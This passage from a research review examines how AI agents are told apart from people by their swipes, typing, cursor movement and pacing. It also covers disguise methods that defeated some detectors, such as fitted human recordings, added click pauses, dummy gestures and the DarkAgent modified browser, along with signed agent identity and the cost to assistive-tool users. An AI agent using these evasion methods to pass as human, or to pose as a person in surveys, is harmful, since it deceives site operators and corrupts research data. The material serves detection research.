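| Low acceleration (20th percentile) | 84% | 77% | 72% | 83% |
| Vertical position at the end | 62% | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Support vector machine, 24 features | 98% | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), 24 features | 100% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

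Path shape was the best single feature for detecting bots from unmodified swipes, and one of the easiest to disguise. Using a curve generated by a formula made path efficiency nearly useless for detection, but duration remained as revealing as before. Fitting a human recording disguised more of the swipe because the recording also supplied human timing.

Fitting a path to a stored swipe can't change where the swipe ends, so detection based on the landing point stayed equally accurate. In the live runs, agents became easier to recognize by their vertical end position in all five groups of apps. Zhu and colleagues explain that agents aim for the center of a screen element, while people's landing points vary. An agent that scatters its touches without knowing the element's exact borders may miss it. The live runs were also new sessions, so different screen content may account for some of the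 increase in accuracy.

In other groups of apps, the same methods hid the path shape less completely. In live runs, the accuracy of maximum deviation fell to between 62 and 72%. Fitted recordings also introduced new faults. In shopping apps, acceleration at the start of a swipe was almost useless for detecting unmodified agents, with 52% accuracy, but reached 83% after the researchers fitted human recordings to the stored swipes. This may be because stretching a recording changes its acceleration.

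The combined detectors remained accurate because several weak clues can add up. Their exact accuracies are less certain than they appear in the table. In another live test on social media apps, the agents used fitted recordings but kept their original tap durations, which should not affect swipes. The support vector machine's accuracy was 98% instead of 88%, and the decision trees' was 100%. Differences of a few points between the methods may therefore be chance. The decision trees stayed at or above 94.5% in every test and every group of apps, so hiding individual features did not make the swipes as a whole look human to a retrained detector.

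### The cost of hiding pauses

Some features are hard to hide because they result from how an agent works. The agents in this study needed time to analyze the screen before each action. One usually paused for 5 to 10 seconds and another for 50 to 80 seconds, while most human pauses were close to zero. A cutoff on pause length identified agents in social media apps with 88% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues filled the pauses with dummy actions. At random moments, about once per second on average, the agent drew a small circle near its last tap. The accuracy of the pause rule fell to 53% when they added these actions to stored recordings, and to 60% in live runs.

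The agents then often failed at their actual tasks, because a dummy gesture could open a menu or change the page without the agent's knowledge. The damage varied between groups of apps:

| Task success | Unmodified agents | Fitted swipes and longer taps | The same with dummy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Office and learning | 58% | 52% | 29% |
| Shopping | 81% | 71% | 60% |
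| Social media | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| Video streaming | 61% | 84% | 75% |

In trip planning, the dummy actions account for nearly all of the drop, since fitted swipes and longer taps lowered the success rate by only four points. In video streaming, the modified agents did better than the unmodified ones. There is no obvious reason why human-like swipes would improve an agent's success that much, so the rates probably also vary by chance from run to run.

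Dummy actions also made the touch input easier to detect. With fitted swipes and longer taps, the best single feature in social media apps had an accuracy of 83%. Adding the circles raised this to nearly 100%, because the circles were so alike. There were also suspiciously many of them. People in the dataset made about 0.4 swipes per tap, while one slow agent with dummy actions made about 55 (33,187 swipes and 601 taps).

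More varied dummy gestures would remove the repetition but could still change the page. Zhu and colleagues propose a small, fast model that finds places where a dummy gesture is harmless. The attacker would then need this second model to hide the slowness of the main model, which takes considerably more effort than adding a curve to a swipe.

Tap duration was far easier to disguise. Unmodified agents tapped for almost no time, so a duration cutoff identified them with 98 to nearly 100% accuracy. Drawing durations from a normal distribution fitted to human taps lowered that accuracy to between 61 and 64%. Tap duration is among the first features to lose their value because this change takes one line of code and there is no obvious way it could make a task fail.

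### Refined typing generators and detector transfer

If every improvement in a generator made it harder to detect, a site could train on the most advanced generator available and expect to catch the rest. In *QUACK!*, Lotto and colleagues tested this idea on typing. They studied malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands, but their detectors use only how long each key is held and the time between keystrokes, which a web page can also record.

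They took 18,816 human typing sessions, kept the keys and replaced the timing with the output of 12 generators:

- Three drew every time independently from the human range.
- Two preserved a simple link. One drew each hold time together with the gap recorded beside it, and the other made each timing depend on the one before.
- Five took the preceding keystrokes into account and used timing statistics from the person who had typed the session.
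- Two were GANs trained on human timing.

For every generator, a random forest that had trained on its typing could recognize it from 70 keystrokes with an AUC above 0.9. Performance rose steeply between 10 and 70 keystrokes and then leveled off, so detection would be much weaker on a short search term or password.

Transfer depended on whether two generators worked similarly. Detectors trained on one kind of independent draw recognized the others almost perfectly but did poorly on generators with a simple link, and the reverse was also true. Detectors trained on either of two histogram generators, which draw from times recorded in a similar context, reached AUCs above 0.9 on the GANs, but detectors trained on the GANs did not reliably recognize the simpler generators. Lotto and colleagues suggest that the GANs imitated only a narrow part of human typing, so training on them did not prepare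 detectors for other kinds of artificial typing.

They then trained one detector on a mixture, with 70% from a histogram generator, 20% from a simple-link generator, 7% from a GAN and 3% from a generator that uses average times. Its AUC was above 0.9 for nine of the 12 generators. The worst results, about 0.71, were for the two simple-link generators, which are among the least refined in the study. One of them was in the mixture, and a detector trained on that generator alone had scored above 0.9. A single model for all bots can therefore be less accurate on some of them than specialized models would be.

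The proportions of the mixture also mattered. A detector whose bot training samples all came from a histogram generator recognized two of the context-based generators almost perfectly. It did much worse on them when samples from a simple-link generator replaced half of that data. In a mixture with 70% histogram data, replacing 5% with samples from one of the two context-based generators improved detection of both. A site may therefore need only a few samples of a new kind of bot to improve detection, but it first has to notice that the new kind exists.

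These results may be optimistic. Lotto and colleagues divided the data by session, so the same person's typing could appear in both training and test data. They also compared stored timings without sending them through a real device, and sending them could have added signs of automation or hidden some.

Differences in the training samples likely explain why detectors trained on simple generators also recognized GANs, while those trained on hand-written tools did no better than chance against KeyboardGen. The histogram generators drew on real human timings, so a detector had to learn fairly subtle faults to recognize them, and the GANs apparently shared those faults. The hand-written tools differed from people so plainly that a detector could succeed with a few crude rules. KeyboardGen was also a better imitation than either GAN, since even a retrained detector reached an AUC of only 0.68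 against it, though the two studies used different people and features.

Site operators who want a detector to last should train it on the best imitations they can build, along with output from simpler generators that work in different ways. This makes the detector harder to evade, because small changes to a known method are unlikely to be enough. It may still miss a generator that has none of the faults in the training data.

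## What still gives automation away when its movements look human?

A neural generator can make a single cursor movement or typed text hard to distinguish from a person's, but other parts of a visit can still reveal automation. The software route that carries input to the page can leave a trace, called a *delivery artifact*, whatever the shape of the movement. The transitions between actions can also look wrong, for example if the program presses a button the instant the cursor arrives. So can the pacing, such as how long the program takes to decide what to do next or to answer a new question.

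### Events that an automation tool leaves out

Choudhary and colleagues tested delivery artifacts by giving an AI agent a series of better disguises. They first recorded 1,025 undisguised sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, controlled a Chrome browser through the automation tool Playwright. The agent carried out ten tasks, including filling in a form, logging in, reading linked Wikipedia pages and dragging an object. The researchers then trained a detector to tell people, conventional bots and AI agents apart, and tested it on all five levels of disguise:

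| Disguise | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 | 100% |
| Hand-written rules for curved paths, longer clicks and random delays | 150 | 100% |
| Paths from a GAN trained on 14,342 human movements | 300 | 100% |
| GAN paths with jitter, durations from Fitts' law and human click timing | 300 | 100% |
| Replay of human movements, fitted to new targets | 524 | 100% |

Three types of model, each trained ten times on different random samples, caught every session. The undisguised sessions also supplied the training data, so the result for them partly reflects memorization. The models had not trained on any of the disguised sessions, so catching those is more impressive.

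Playwright left out events that a physical device produces, so the detector could ignore the shape of the movements. None of the undisguised sessions contained usable wheel data, and mousemove events were sparse or missing before clicks. The agent's scroll events arrived at very regular intervals. Even in the replay sessions, the human recording covered only the cursor's path, and a separate command made the final click with no cursor movement leading up to it.

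To find which features mattered, Choudhary and colleagues removed numerical features one at a time for as long as the detector still caught every agent. Two of the 17 remained: the number of mousemove events per second and the variation in click duration. The detector needed none of the features designed to capture an agent's pauses for thought. The researchers concluded that it recognizes the automation tool rather than the agent's reasoning. However, the model always kept seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session had any keyboard events, so the two numerical features may not be enough alone.

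Choudhary and colleagues attribute detection partly to clicks made through the tool having almost identical durations, but three of their four disguises drew click durations at random from a human-like range. Either the tool did not apply these durations, or the detector relied on something else in those sessions.

### Did the detector recognize the tool or the recording?

The human data came from more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse. They never typed or scrolled, while many of the agent's tasks required one or the other. A detector could have reached 100% by classifying any session with typing as an agent's.

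Choudhary and colleagues removed every feature linked to typing, scrolling or pauses, and could still identify every agent at all five levels from the remaining nine. Identification therefore didn't depend on the removed features. But one of the nine, mousemove events per second, also varies with the task, since people move the mouse much less when reading than when solving a visual puzzle.

People and the agent were also recorded differently. Software sampled people's cursors at a fixed rate, by default 240 times per second, while the agent's sessions consisted of browser events. Choudhary and colleagues recorded no people with the agent's script, so their detector might have labeled a real person on the agent's test pages as an agent. Recording even a few people on those pages would have settled this.

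Wang and colleagues recorded people and seven undisguised agents on the same website, with the same script and tasks. The agents produced a single mousemove event at each click, while people produced continuous streams of them. No comparable evidence supports the claim that replayed human movements remain detectable.

The same tool also delivered the input at every level, so the five results are not independent evidence. Choudhary and colleagues expect the same gaps in other tools that control the browser through the same protocol, but did not test any. They expect input from the operating system or hardware, which they left out, to evade their detector.

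Delivery artifacts usually come from particular tools' defaults, which programmers can change. *Is This Really You?* (2020), a study of how websites check suspicious logins, describes a tool that waited the same time between all keystrokes and released the mouse button zero milliseconds after pressing it. The researchers replaced the zero delay with a more realistic random one. Some artifacts are harder to remove because the browser can distort timing that a generator got right. In Wang and colleagues' study, one agent's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys, but the page recorded an average of about 5, probably because the browser buffered the events and processed them in bursts.

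### Changing the browser and the behavior together

Nilforushan and colleagues tested an attack that changes how input reaches the page as well as the movements. Their agent, DarkAgent, uses a modified browser that hides signs of automation and passes generated input to the page as it would input from a physical device. MouseGen generates the mouse movements, and KeyboardGen generates the typing.

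The researchers ran 12 sessions with each combination of browser and input on their own test site. Their detector had three parts: a model of the browser's properties, a set of consistency rules, and a behavioral classifier trained on Wang and colleagues' data. It flagged a session if any part did. The table shows how many sessions it flagged:

| | Default input | Generated mouse and keyboard input |
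|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Modified browser | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Changing only the input or only the browser did not prevent detection. The rules caught all 12 sessions with generated input in the ordinary browser, though the behavioral classifier flagged none of them. The classifier caught all 12 sessions with default input in the modified browser, where the rules found nothing wrong. It also caught all 24 sessions in the modified browser that combined generated mouse movements with default typing, or the reverse.

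Nilforushan and colleagues delivered generated input to an ordinary browser through the protocol that Playwright uses. The detector's rules flagged all 12 sessions, partly because the pressure value was 0 instead of 0.5 while the mouse button was down. After the researchers corrected the faulty event properties, the rules flagged none, and the whole detector caught only 3 of 12, even though the protocol still merged some cursor events. This result is directly relevant to Choudhary and colleagues' prediction about other tools, because it shows that delivery through this protocol doesn't always give automation away, at least to this detector.

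The two studies' measurements don't conflict. Choudhary and colleagues held the tool fixed and varied the movement, while Nilforushan and colleagues varied both. Nobody has run Choudhary and colleagues' detector on DarkAgent. It might still find other signs of automation, but DarkAgent should produce the events whose absence explained the detector's success.

The zero in the table is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 sessions. A detector that catches 22% of such sessions in the long run would still miss all 12 about one time in 20. The behavioral classifier had not been trained on DarkAgent. The false-positive rate of 2.58% represents four false alarms in 155 human sessions from Wang and colleagues' data, and the rate could be higher for visitors to a different site.

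### The pause before a click

A classifier retrained on nine mouse features separated DarkAgent's runs from human sessions with an AUC of 0.986. Nilforushan and colleagues had DarkAgent fill in two forms five times each and compared these 10 runs with 11 human sessions from six people. The forms and human recordings came from AgentShield, another detection study, whose frozen detectors flagged none of the DarkAgent runs.

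MouseGen's cursor movements looked human. Speed alone gave an AUC of 0.500 and path straightness gave 0.527, both close to guessing. But the agent clicked too soon after moving. People waited a median of 58 milliseconds between the last cursor movement and pressing the button, while the agent waited 15.5. MouseGen generated the path to the target, and the browser then pressed the button almost immediately because nothing in the program modeled the delay between the two steps.

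The researchers then added pauses drawn from human clicks in Wang and colleagues' data and repeated the ten runs. The agent's median pause rose to 63.5 milliseconds, and the mouse AUC fell to 0.782.

Some of that fall may be chance, since the researchers did not test the difference between the two sets of runs directly. KeyboardGen stayed the same, yet its typing AUC fell from 0.680 to 0.646, which gives a rough idea of the variation. The mouse AUC fell six times as much, so the pause probably explains most of its fall.

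The exact length of the human pause is less certain because the form pages recorded cursor positions only at intervals of more than 40 milliseconds. If a cursor stops 20 milliseconds before the click, but the page last recorded a movement 35 milliseconds before the stop, the measured pause is 55 milliseconds. The agent's sessions had the same limitation, but a site that records positions more often might find different medians for both humans and the agent.

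The missing pause before a click is a flaw in current tools, and it is easy to fix. To imitate the pause, an attacker needs only recordings of human clicks, which public datasets contain. The web agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* already waits a random time before each click.

Matching each pause to its context is harder. Even with randomly drawn human pauses, the mouse AUC was 0.782, significantly above the result with shuffled labels, possibly because people pause longer after some movements, such as those toward small targets, and random draws don't reproduce this pattern.

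Clicking also involves only one of the transitions between actions. After clicking on a text field, a person with a desktop mouse often has to move a hand back to the keyboard before typing. Four kinds of action (moving, clicking, typing and scrolling) make up to 16 ordered pairs, and an attacker may have to model many of them. A single model trained on complete sessions could learn all the transitions together, but it would need recordings of people doing all four in one visit, whereas MouseGen and KeyboardGen learned from separate datasets.

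### Reacting to a new field

Pacing depends on the part of the program that decides what to do. One of the two forms shows new fields after the visitor answers earlier ones and records how long the visitor takes to respond. DarkAgent averaged 3.74 seconds (range 3.28 to 4.17), while people averaged 4.72 seconds and varied much more (range 2.15 to 9.02). These figures come from only five agent sessions and six human ones, so one or two slow people could account for much of the difference.

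A single reaction would not identify this agent, because all its reaction times fall within the human range. Its regularity might identify it over a longer form. Suppose a quarter of human reactions take between 3.28 and 4.17 seconds. If reactions were independent, only about one person in a million would stay within that range ten times in a row. One person's reactions are correlated, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

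The agent's 3.74-second delay can't be due only to planning, the cause Nilforushan and colleagues give, because the same planner reacted in 0.03 seconds with default input. The planner may have chosen several actions in advance, in which case much of the delay came from moving the cursor and other steps of the generated input.

They also name timing between actions as a signal defenders can still use, although their own test found no significant difference in pacing between the agent and people. The samples were too small to rule out a difference, so the regular reactions are a promising lead that needs a larger study.

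A larger study of online surveys measured pacing more coarsely. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each and compared the 360 runs with 3,242 people. They prompted the agents to vary their pace and include some thinking pauses. They report that the agents' timing and other behavioral measures differed from people's far less than their free-text answers did.

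The distance measure exaggerates this contrast. It represents each text answer as 1,024 numbers and each timing as one, then combines the differences across them. A difference of half a standard deviation in every number gives a distance of 16 for a text and 0.5 for a timing. The text distances for commercial agents were about 16. The measure also compares only averages, so an agent that always took exactly the average human time would have a distance of zero. This means it could not detect the kind of regularity that DarkAgent showed.

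The survey shows that a prompt alone does not give every agent human pacing. The commercial agent Manus took a median of 0.1 seconds or less to enter each of its first four short answers. A prompt reaches only the language model, while the software that carries out the model's commands often controls the timing.

Sites can also design pages to bring out differences in pacing. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that waits a random 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click before showing a confirmation, to test which agents wait for it. Using this page, four other test pages and network connection data, the researchers identified six AI agents, people and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy. The classifier combined features from several of these sources, so the result doesn't show how much pacing contributed.

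### What pacing costs to imitate

An agent can easily disguise the regularity of its reaction times by adding random delays, as long as a slower visit is acceptable. Delays cannot make it faster, however, so an agent that needs at least 3.28 seconds to react can imitate slow people but not someone who answers in 2.15 seconds. This limit comes from the speed of current models and software, and faster ones would remove it.

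A program can also avoid thinking pauses by planning ahead. In Choudhary and colleagues' replay sessions, the agent worked out all its actions first and then carried them out with human-like timing. This works only if nothing unexpected appears on the page. When a form shows a question that depends on an earlier answer, the agent has to look at the page and decide again. Filling the pauses with harmless-looking actions can interfere with the task. The phone agents that drew small circles while they were thinking often failed at their tasks.

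Nilforushan and colleagues suggest making small changes to the page during an action. If a button moves while the cursor is moving toward it, a person will usually notice and correct the movement. Current agents look at the page, choose a fixed target and then act, so the cursor may continue to the old position. A program could avoid this by checking the button's position continuously, but it would also have to imitate how long people take to notice the change and how they correct course. This is harder than adding a pause before a click, because the program has to respond to the page during the movement.

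Nobody has yet tested this method on people. Nilforushan and colleagues warn that it would be useful only if it rarely flagged visitors with slow connections or assistive input devices, whose reactions may also reach the page late.

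## What does this mean for capable AI agents?

Popular AI agents were easy to recognize by their input in early 2026, mostly because their developers had not tried to make them move or type like people. Better models alone will not change this, since a model's skill at planning has little to do with how its software moves the cursor. Separate generators of human-like input can make agents harder to recognize, and sites then have to decide which agents to admit and how many people they are willing to mistakenly flag as bots.

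### How agents act by default

For *FP-Agent*, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran five commercial and two open-source agents 1,000 times each on their test website. The agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts, and 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions.

The researchers measured how well their classifier recognized each agent with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the agent Manus, precision is the share of sessions labeled "Manus" that really came from Manus, and recall is the share of Manus sessions that received that label:

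F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is closer to the lower of the two. Across the seven agents and the students, a classifier that used behavior had an F1 of 0.999, while one that used browser properties such as screen size and fonts had an F1 of 0.82. The second classifier did worse because three of the agents had identical browser properties when they ran on the same computer.

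The agents' typing was especially distinctive. The table gives the average gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, followed by the hold time:

| Agent | How it entered text | Gap (ms) | Hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut | – | – |
| Atlas, Comet | Triggered a paste event from software | – | – |
| Claude | Set the field's value directly | – | – |
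| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters, the rest at once | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 |

Even Manus, the slowest typist of the three, needed only about 54 milliseconds per character, while most people need 200 to 400.

These numbers reflect the agents' tools and are only weak evidence about the models behind them. Skyvern's source code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a 10-millisecond wait between keys, which matches the measurements. A programmer could change that delay without touching the model. Scrolling also depended on the software. Agents that appeared to read the page's code jumped straight to the target element, while those that seemed to work from screenshots scrolled in short steps.

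The score of 0.999 is for tasks the classifier had seen in training. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioral classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the new mistakes may have confused one agent with another, which matters less to a site that only wants to tell people from agents. Adding browser properties raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the training and test data came from the same computers. When Nilforushan and colleagues trained a model on the browser data from this study, its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.62 on devices it had not seen.

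Nilforushan and colleagues tested DarkAgent on two forms from *AgentShield*, an October 2026 study by Ali, Polakis and colleagues. *AgentShield*'s two detectors missed every DarkAgent run, but Nilforushan and colleagues report that the detectors flagged all 139 runs of agents in their default configuration. The 11 human sessions came from the study's own authors, so they could easily leave out kinds of visitors that the detectors would wrongly flag.

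Detectors trained only on data from people and older bots do worse. Besides the small neural network described earlier, Choudhary and colleagues tested two other models of this kind, which misclassified 30.0% and 34.5% of undisguised agent sessions as human. They credit their main detector's perfect score to its separate class for AI agents, but they also trained it on real agent sessions, which may explain the score equally well.

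### What a prompt can change

*AgentShield* also tested agents told to imitate people, and left fully custom agents to future work. A prompt can affect only what the model controls. On the forum task, Wang and colleagues told every agent to type with keystrokes and not to paste. Only Claude switched from direct entry to keystrokes, and its hold times and the gaps between its keystrokes were below one millisecond.

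*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for researchers who run online studies, described typing and mouse data as hard for agents to fake consistently. It argued that human motor patterns are harder to copy than human writing, though it noted that newer models already varied their cursor movements. This case for detection was reasonable for agents that relied only on prompting, but separate generators such as MouseGen have since weakened it.

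### Can a site identify the model?

Even if a generator disguises an agent's movements, the site can still record what the agent does and when. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested whether this information is enough to identify the underlying model. They gave 14 models the same tasks on an encyclopedia and a shopping site, and used a script to record clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes. All the models used the same *harness*, the software that turns a model's decisions into browser actions.

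The study's highest F1, 96%, was for the most recognizable model on one set of tasks. The average over all models and tasks was about 75%, compared with roughly 7% for guessing. Most of the evidence came from pacing, such as the time before the first action and the variation in pauses. Pacing may differ between models because some are larger or reason for longer before acting, but server speed may also contribute. The researchers changed the serving software for three models without losing much accuracy, but they did not vary the hardware or its location.

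Adding random delays was not enough to hide these differences. Detection accuracy fell sharply at first, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of it by relying more on where the agent clicked and how often it followed links. Prompting the agent to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one set of shopping tasks, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

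However, the classifier recognized a combination of model and harness. When the researchers trained it with one harness and tested it with another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses restored F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also had difficulty distinguishing models missing from its training data from known ones. The AUC was above 0.60 in most cases, but it was below 0.5 for the most recognizable model on three of the four sets of tasks.

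The experiment shows that an agent's choices and pacing contain information that a mouse or typing generator leaves unchanged. It does not show that an agent's choices would distinguish it from a person, because it included no people and assumed that the site had already identified the visitor as an agent.

### Would better agents end behavioral detection?

Whether an agent's cursor movement and typing look human depends far more on the quality of the generator than on that of the model, so behavioral detection won't necessarily fail as agents become more capable. A weaker planner connected to DarkAgent's generators would move the cursor just as convincingly. The agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* relies on hand-written rules for its movements, which can make them easy to recognize even when the planner is capable.

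A site could therefore lose this evidence as soon as good generators become easy to install, even if models don't improve further. Training a detector on other disguised tools may not help. In a test by Nilforushan and colleagues, combined detectors trained on other tools caught none of 12 DarkAgent sessions, with an AUC of 0.53.

A better model could matter more for pacing, since faster decisions shorten the pauses between actions. Most of the agents Wang and colleagues tested completed their tasks within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten to book a flight. Lugoloobi and colleagues, however, found no link between a model's overall ability and how easily their classifier recognized it. Their classifier tells models apart from each other, so this result doesn't show whether more capable models pace themselves more like people.

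Better planning might also remove some behavior that gives an agent away. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, possibly because it was trying several suggestions from its model. A more reliable planner would need to do this less. But better planning could also make an agent easier to detect, for example if it always took the shortest route to a page while people explored and changed their minds. Testing this would require comparing weaker models, stronger models and people on the same tasks, with the same input generator for every model. None of the experiments described here did this.

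The most direct way for a capable model to weaken detection may be to write or adapt a generator. This is mostly ordinary programming, such as collecting recordings, training a network and comparing its output with human input. Current models are good at such work, so an attacker may no longer need these skills. But in the agent experiments described here, human researchers or developers designed the movement software. So the experiments don't measure how well an agent could build its own generator, or how quickly it could adapt one after a site retrained its detector.

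### Raising the cost and watching longer

A detector can still be useful if evading it makes automation slower or more expensive. Suppose a bot posts a 300-character comment. Pasting it takes almost no time, and typing it at Manus's speed takes about 16 seconds. Most people would take one to two minutes. For 10,000 comments, typing at human speed would add about 170 to 330 hours of browser time. An attacker can run many browsers at once, so the extra time mainly adds computing costs, but these could make low-value spam unprofitable.

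More computers would not help with other costs, such as the tasks that fail when an agent fills its pauses with dummy actions.

Sites can also collect evidence for longer. In *FP-Agent*, the behavioral classifier kept improving for about three minutes, as long as many visits lasted. With browser properties included, accuracy leveled off after about one minute. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed many actions to identify an agent's model, with an average F1 of 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

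Some commercial services have moved in this direction. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* announced a system that scores behavior throughout a visit and can recheck a visitor who has already passed a challenge. Cloudflare's reason, given in *Introducing Precursor*, is that modern automation can look legitimate in short bursts. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that visitors can't escape the checks by resetting a session, so an attacker might not avoid them by keeping each visit short. Verdict says the goal is to make imitation more demanding for bot operators, but this is not a measured result.

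Evidence from written answers also favors examining whole visits. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compared several ways of producing survey answers with AI. Single answers looked alike whichever method produced them. The signs of AI use appeared across a respondent's answers, for instance in how many questions they answered and whether they reused text. Weak evidence similarly added up over a session in the earlier calculation for mouse movements.

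Detectors can also use evidence other than behavior. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues distinguished six AI agents from people and from each other using only network data, web requests and browser properties. Attempts to conceal the agents often made them easier to detect. But some agents still got past every working defense on the researchers' test sites, so detectable agents were not always blocked. The human data came from the researchers' own computers, which makes agents easier to tell from people than they would be on a busy site.

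### Signed agent identity

A site can let agents identify themselves instead of trying to catch every one. *Web Bot Auth*, an emerging method for this, uses digital signatures. An agent's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. Another program can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

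Honest operators have a reason to use this method. *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (Raman and Vasilakakis, 2025) describes a trial version for Amazon's cloud browser. Raman and Vasilakakis expected signing to spare agents some CAPTCHAs and let site owners choose which agents to admit. Amazon also planned to give each customer its own key, so that a site could recognize the business behind an agent.

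Signing remains voluntary. Wang and colleagues listed Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that did not take part, and noted that participants can choose which requests to sign. Agents that identify themselves may also be blocked for it. When the researchers set up a commercial filter to block AI bots, it completely stopped only one agent, which was listed in the provider's directory of known bots. If sites use signatures mainly to block agents, operators who want access will have little reason to sign.

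Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a valid signature identifies who vouches for a program but does not show that the program uses a language model. An ordinary script could send thousands of junk requests under an agent's identity. This matters to the growing number of sites that welcome agents but want to keep out simple bots.

Xu and Li propose asking for evidence that a model is taking part. In one test, eight language models answered 96.5% of reading puzzles correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In another, classifiers separated people, bots and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8% on 720 visits from 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. The puzzles would not stop a script that paid a model to solve them and did everything else itself, but the fee would make each request more expensive.

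Google Cloud warns that a trusted identity won't stop attacks by compromised or rogue agents, and plans to consider an agent's actions and its behavior over time along with its identity. Signing can separate declared agents from other traffic, but that traffic still includes both people and disguised agents, which a site still has to tell apart.

### The cost to people who use assistive tools

The signs that make ordinary agents easy to detect also occur in some people's input. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase without any keystrokes, much as several agents do. People who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, often navigate with the keyboard, so their clicks can look like a script's.

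The main agent studies do not measure how often detectors flag people who use assistive tools. Wang and colleagues recorded only university students. Nilforushan and colleagues measured false positives on the same recordings and state that their rate does not represent visitors with assistive tools. The overall rate could be low even if the rate for this group is very high. If 1% of visitors use such tools and a detector flags half of them and 1% of everyone else, it flags about 1.5% of all visitors.

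Stricter cutoffs make the problem worse. The following calculation uses the AUC of 0.72 for single MouseGen movements and the same normal distributions as before. It assumes, purely for illustration, that movements made with an assistive device score one standard deviation more machine-like than other people's:

| Generated movements caught | Other people's movements flagged | Assistive-device movements flagged |
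|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | 9% |
| 21% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 57% |

To catch half of the generated movements, the site would have to flag more than half of those made with assistive devices. The real shift could be smaller or larger and would differ between devices, so a site would need recordings from people who use them before tightening its cutoff.

Traps for bots can have a similar effect. Rilla and colleagues added a checkbox to their survey that was invisible on screen but detectable by software. They note that researchers often recommend such hidden elements. But screen readers also work from the page's code and may announce a transparent box as an ordinary question. A blind person who ticked it would then fail the check.

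Sites can reduce the harm by asking a visitor with a high score for other evidence instead of blocking them at once. That alternative has to be accessible too, since a visual puzzle would exclude some of the same people. AI agents can also serve as assistive tools, for example for someone who finds it painful to type or use a mouse, and a site that blocks all agents would block that person's means of using it.

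### Should agents imitate people?

Supporters of humanized agents can argue that the agent acts for a person who is entitled to use the site. If that person may book a flight by hand, supporters may see no reason for the airline to reject the same booking from the person's software. Wang and colleagues say that much AI traffic is benign, including agents that carry out tasks for their users. A site that blocks these agents may be protecting its advertising income or its own booking service more than its security. On this view, human-like input restores access the user should have had anyway.

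Agents and their users also have legitimate reasons to hide some information. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious site could identify the model and show it instructions chosen to exploit its weaknesses. The site could also lead an expensive model through needlessly complicated pages to run up the user's costs. These risks are reasons to conceal which model is running, but an agent can do that while still declaring that it is an agent.

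Site owners object that disguised agents take away their ability to set rules. Fayolle and colleagues report that AI traffic increases server use and hosting fees, reduces advertising revenue and gives owners less control over their content. They also note that owners may want to admit some agents while blocking programs that collect training data. Owners can't do this if every program imitates a person. The same disguise would help people who test stolen passwords or buy up tickets for resale.

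Detecting an agent does not reveal its user's purpose. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* claims that legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics. If this means that all agents look alike, the experiments above contradict it, since researchers could tell many products apart. But the same product would type at the same speed for an honest customer as for a fraudster. To tell these users apart, a site has to look at what the agent does, such as trying hundreds of passwords.

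The case for imitation is weakest where a site needs a human being. Researchers who run online surveys pay for people's own answers, so an agent that poses as a person corrupts the data even if it does no other harm. Rilla and colleagues built their survey agents to study this threat. It is less obvious that a site needs to know whether a person or an agent is making a routine purchase, and a signed request could satisfy both sides if the site admitted agents that identify themselves. If the site refuses all agents, a more accurate detector can't settle the disagreement over who may decide how a customer uses the service.
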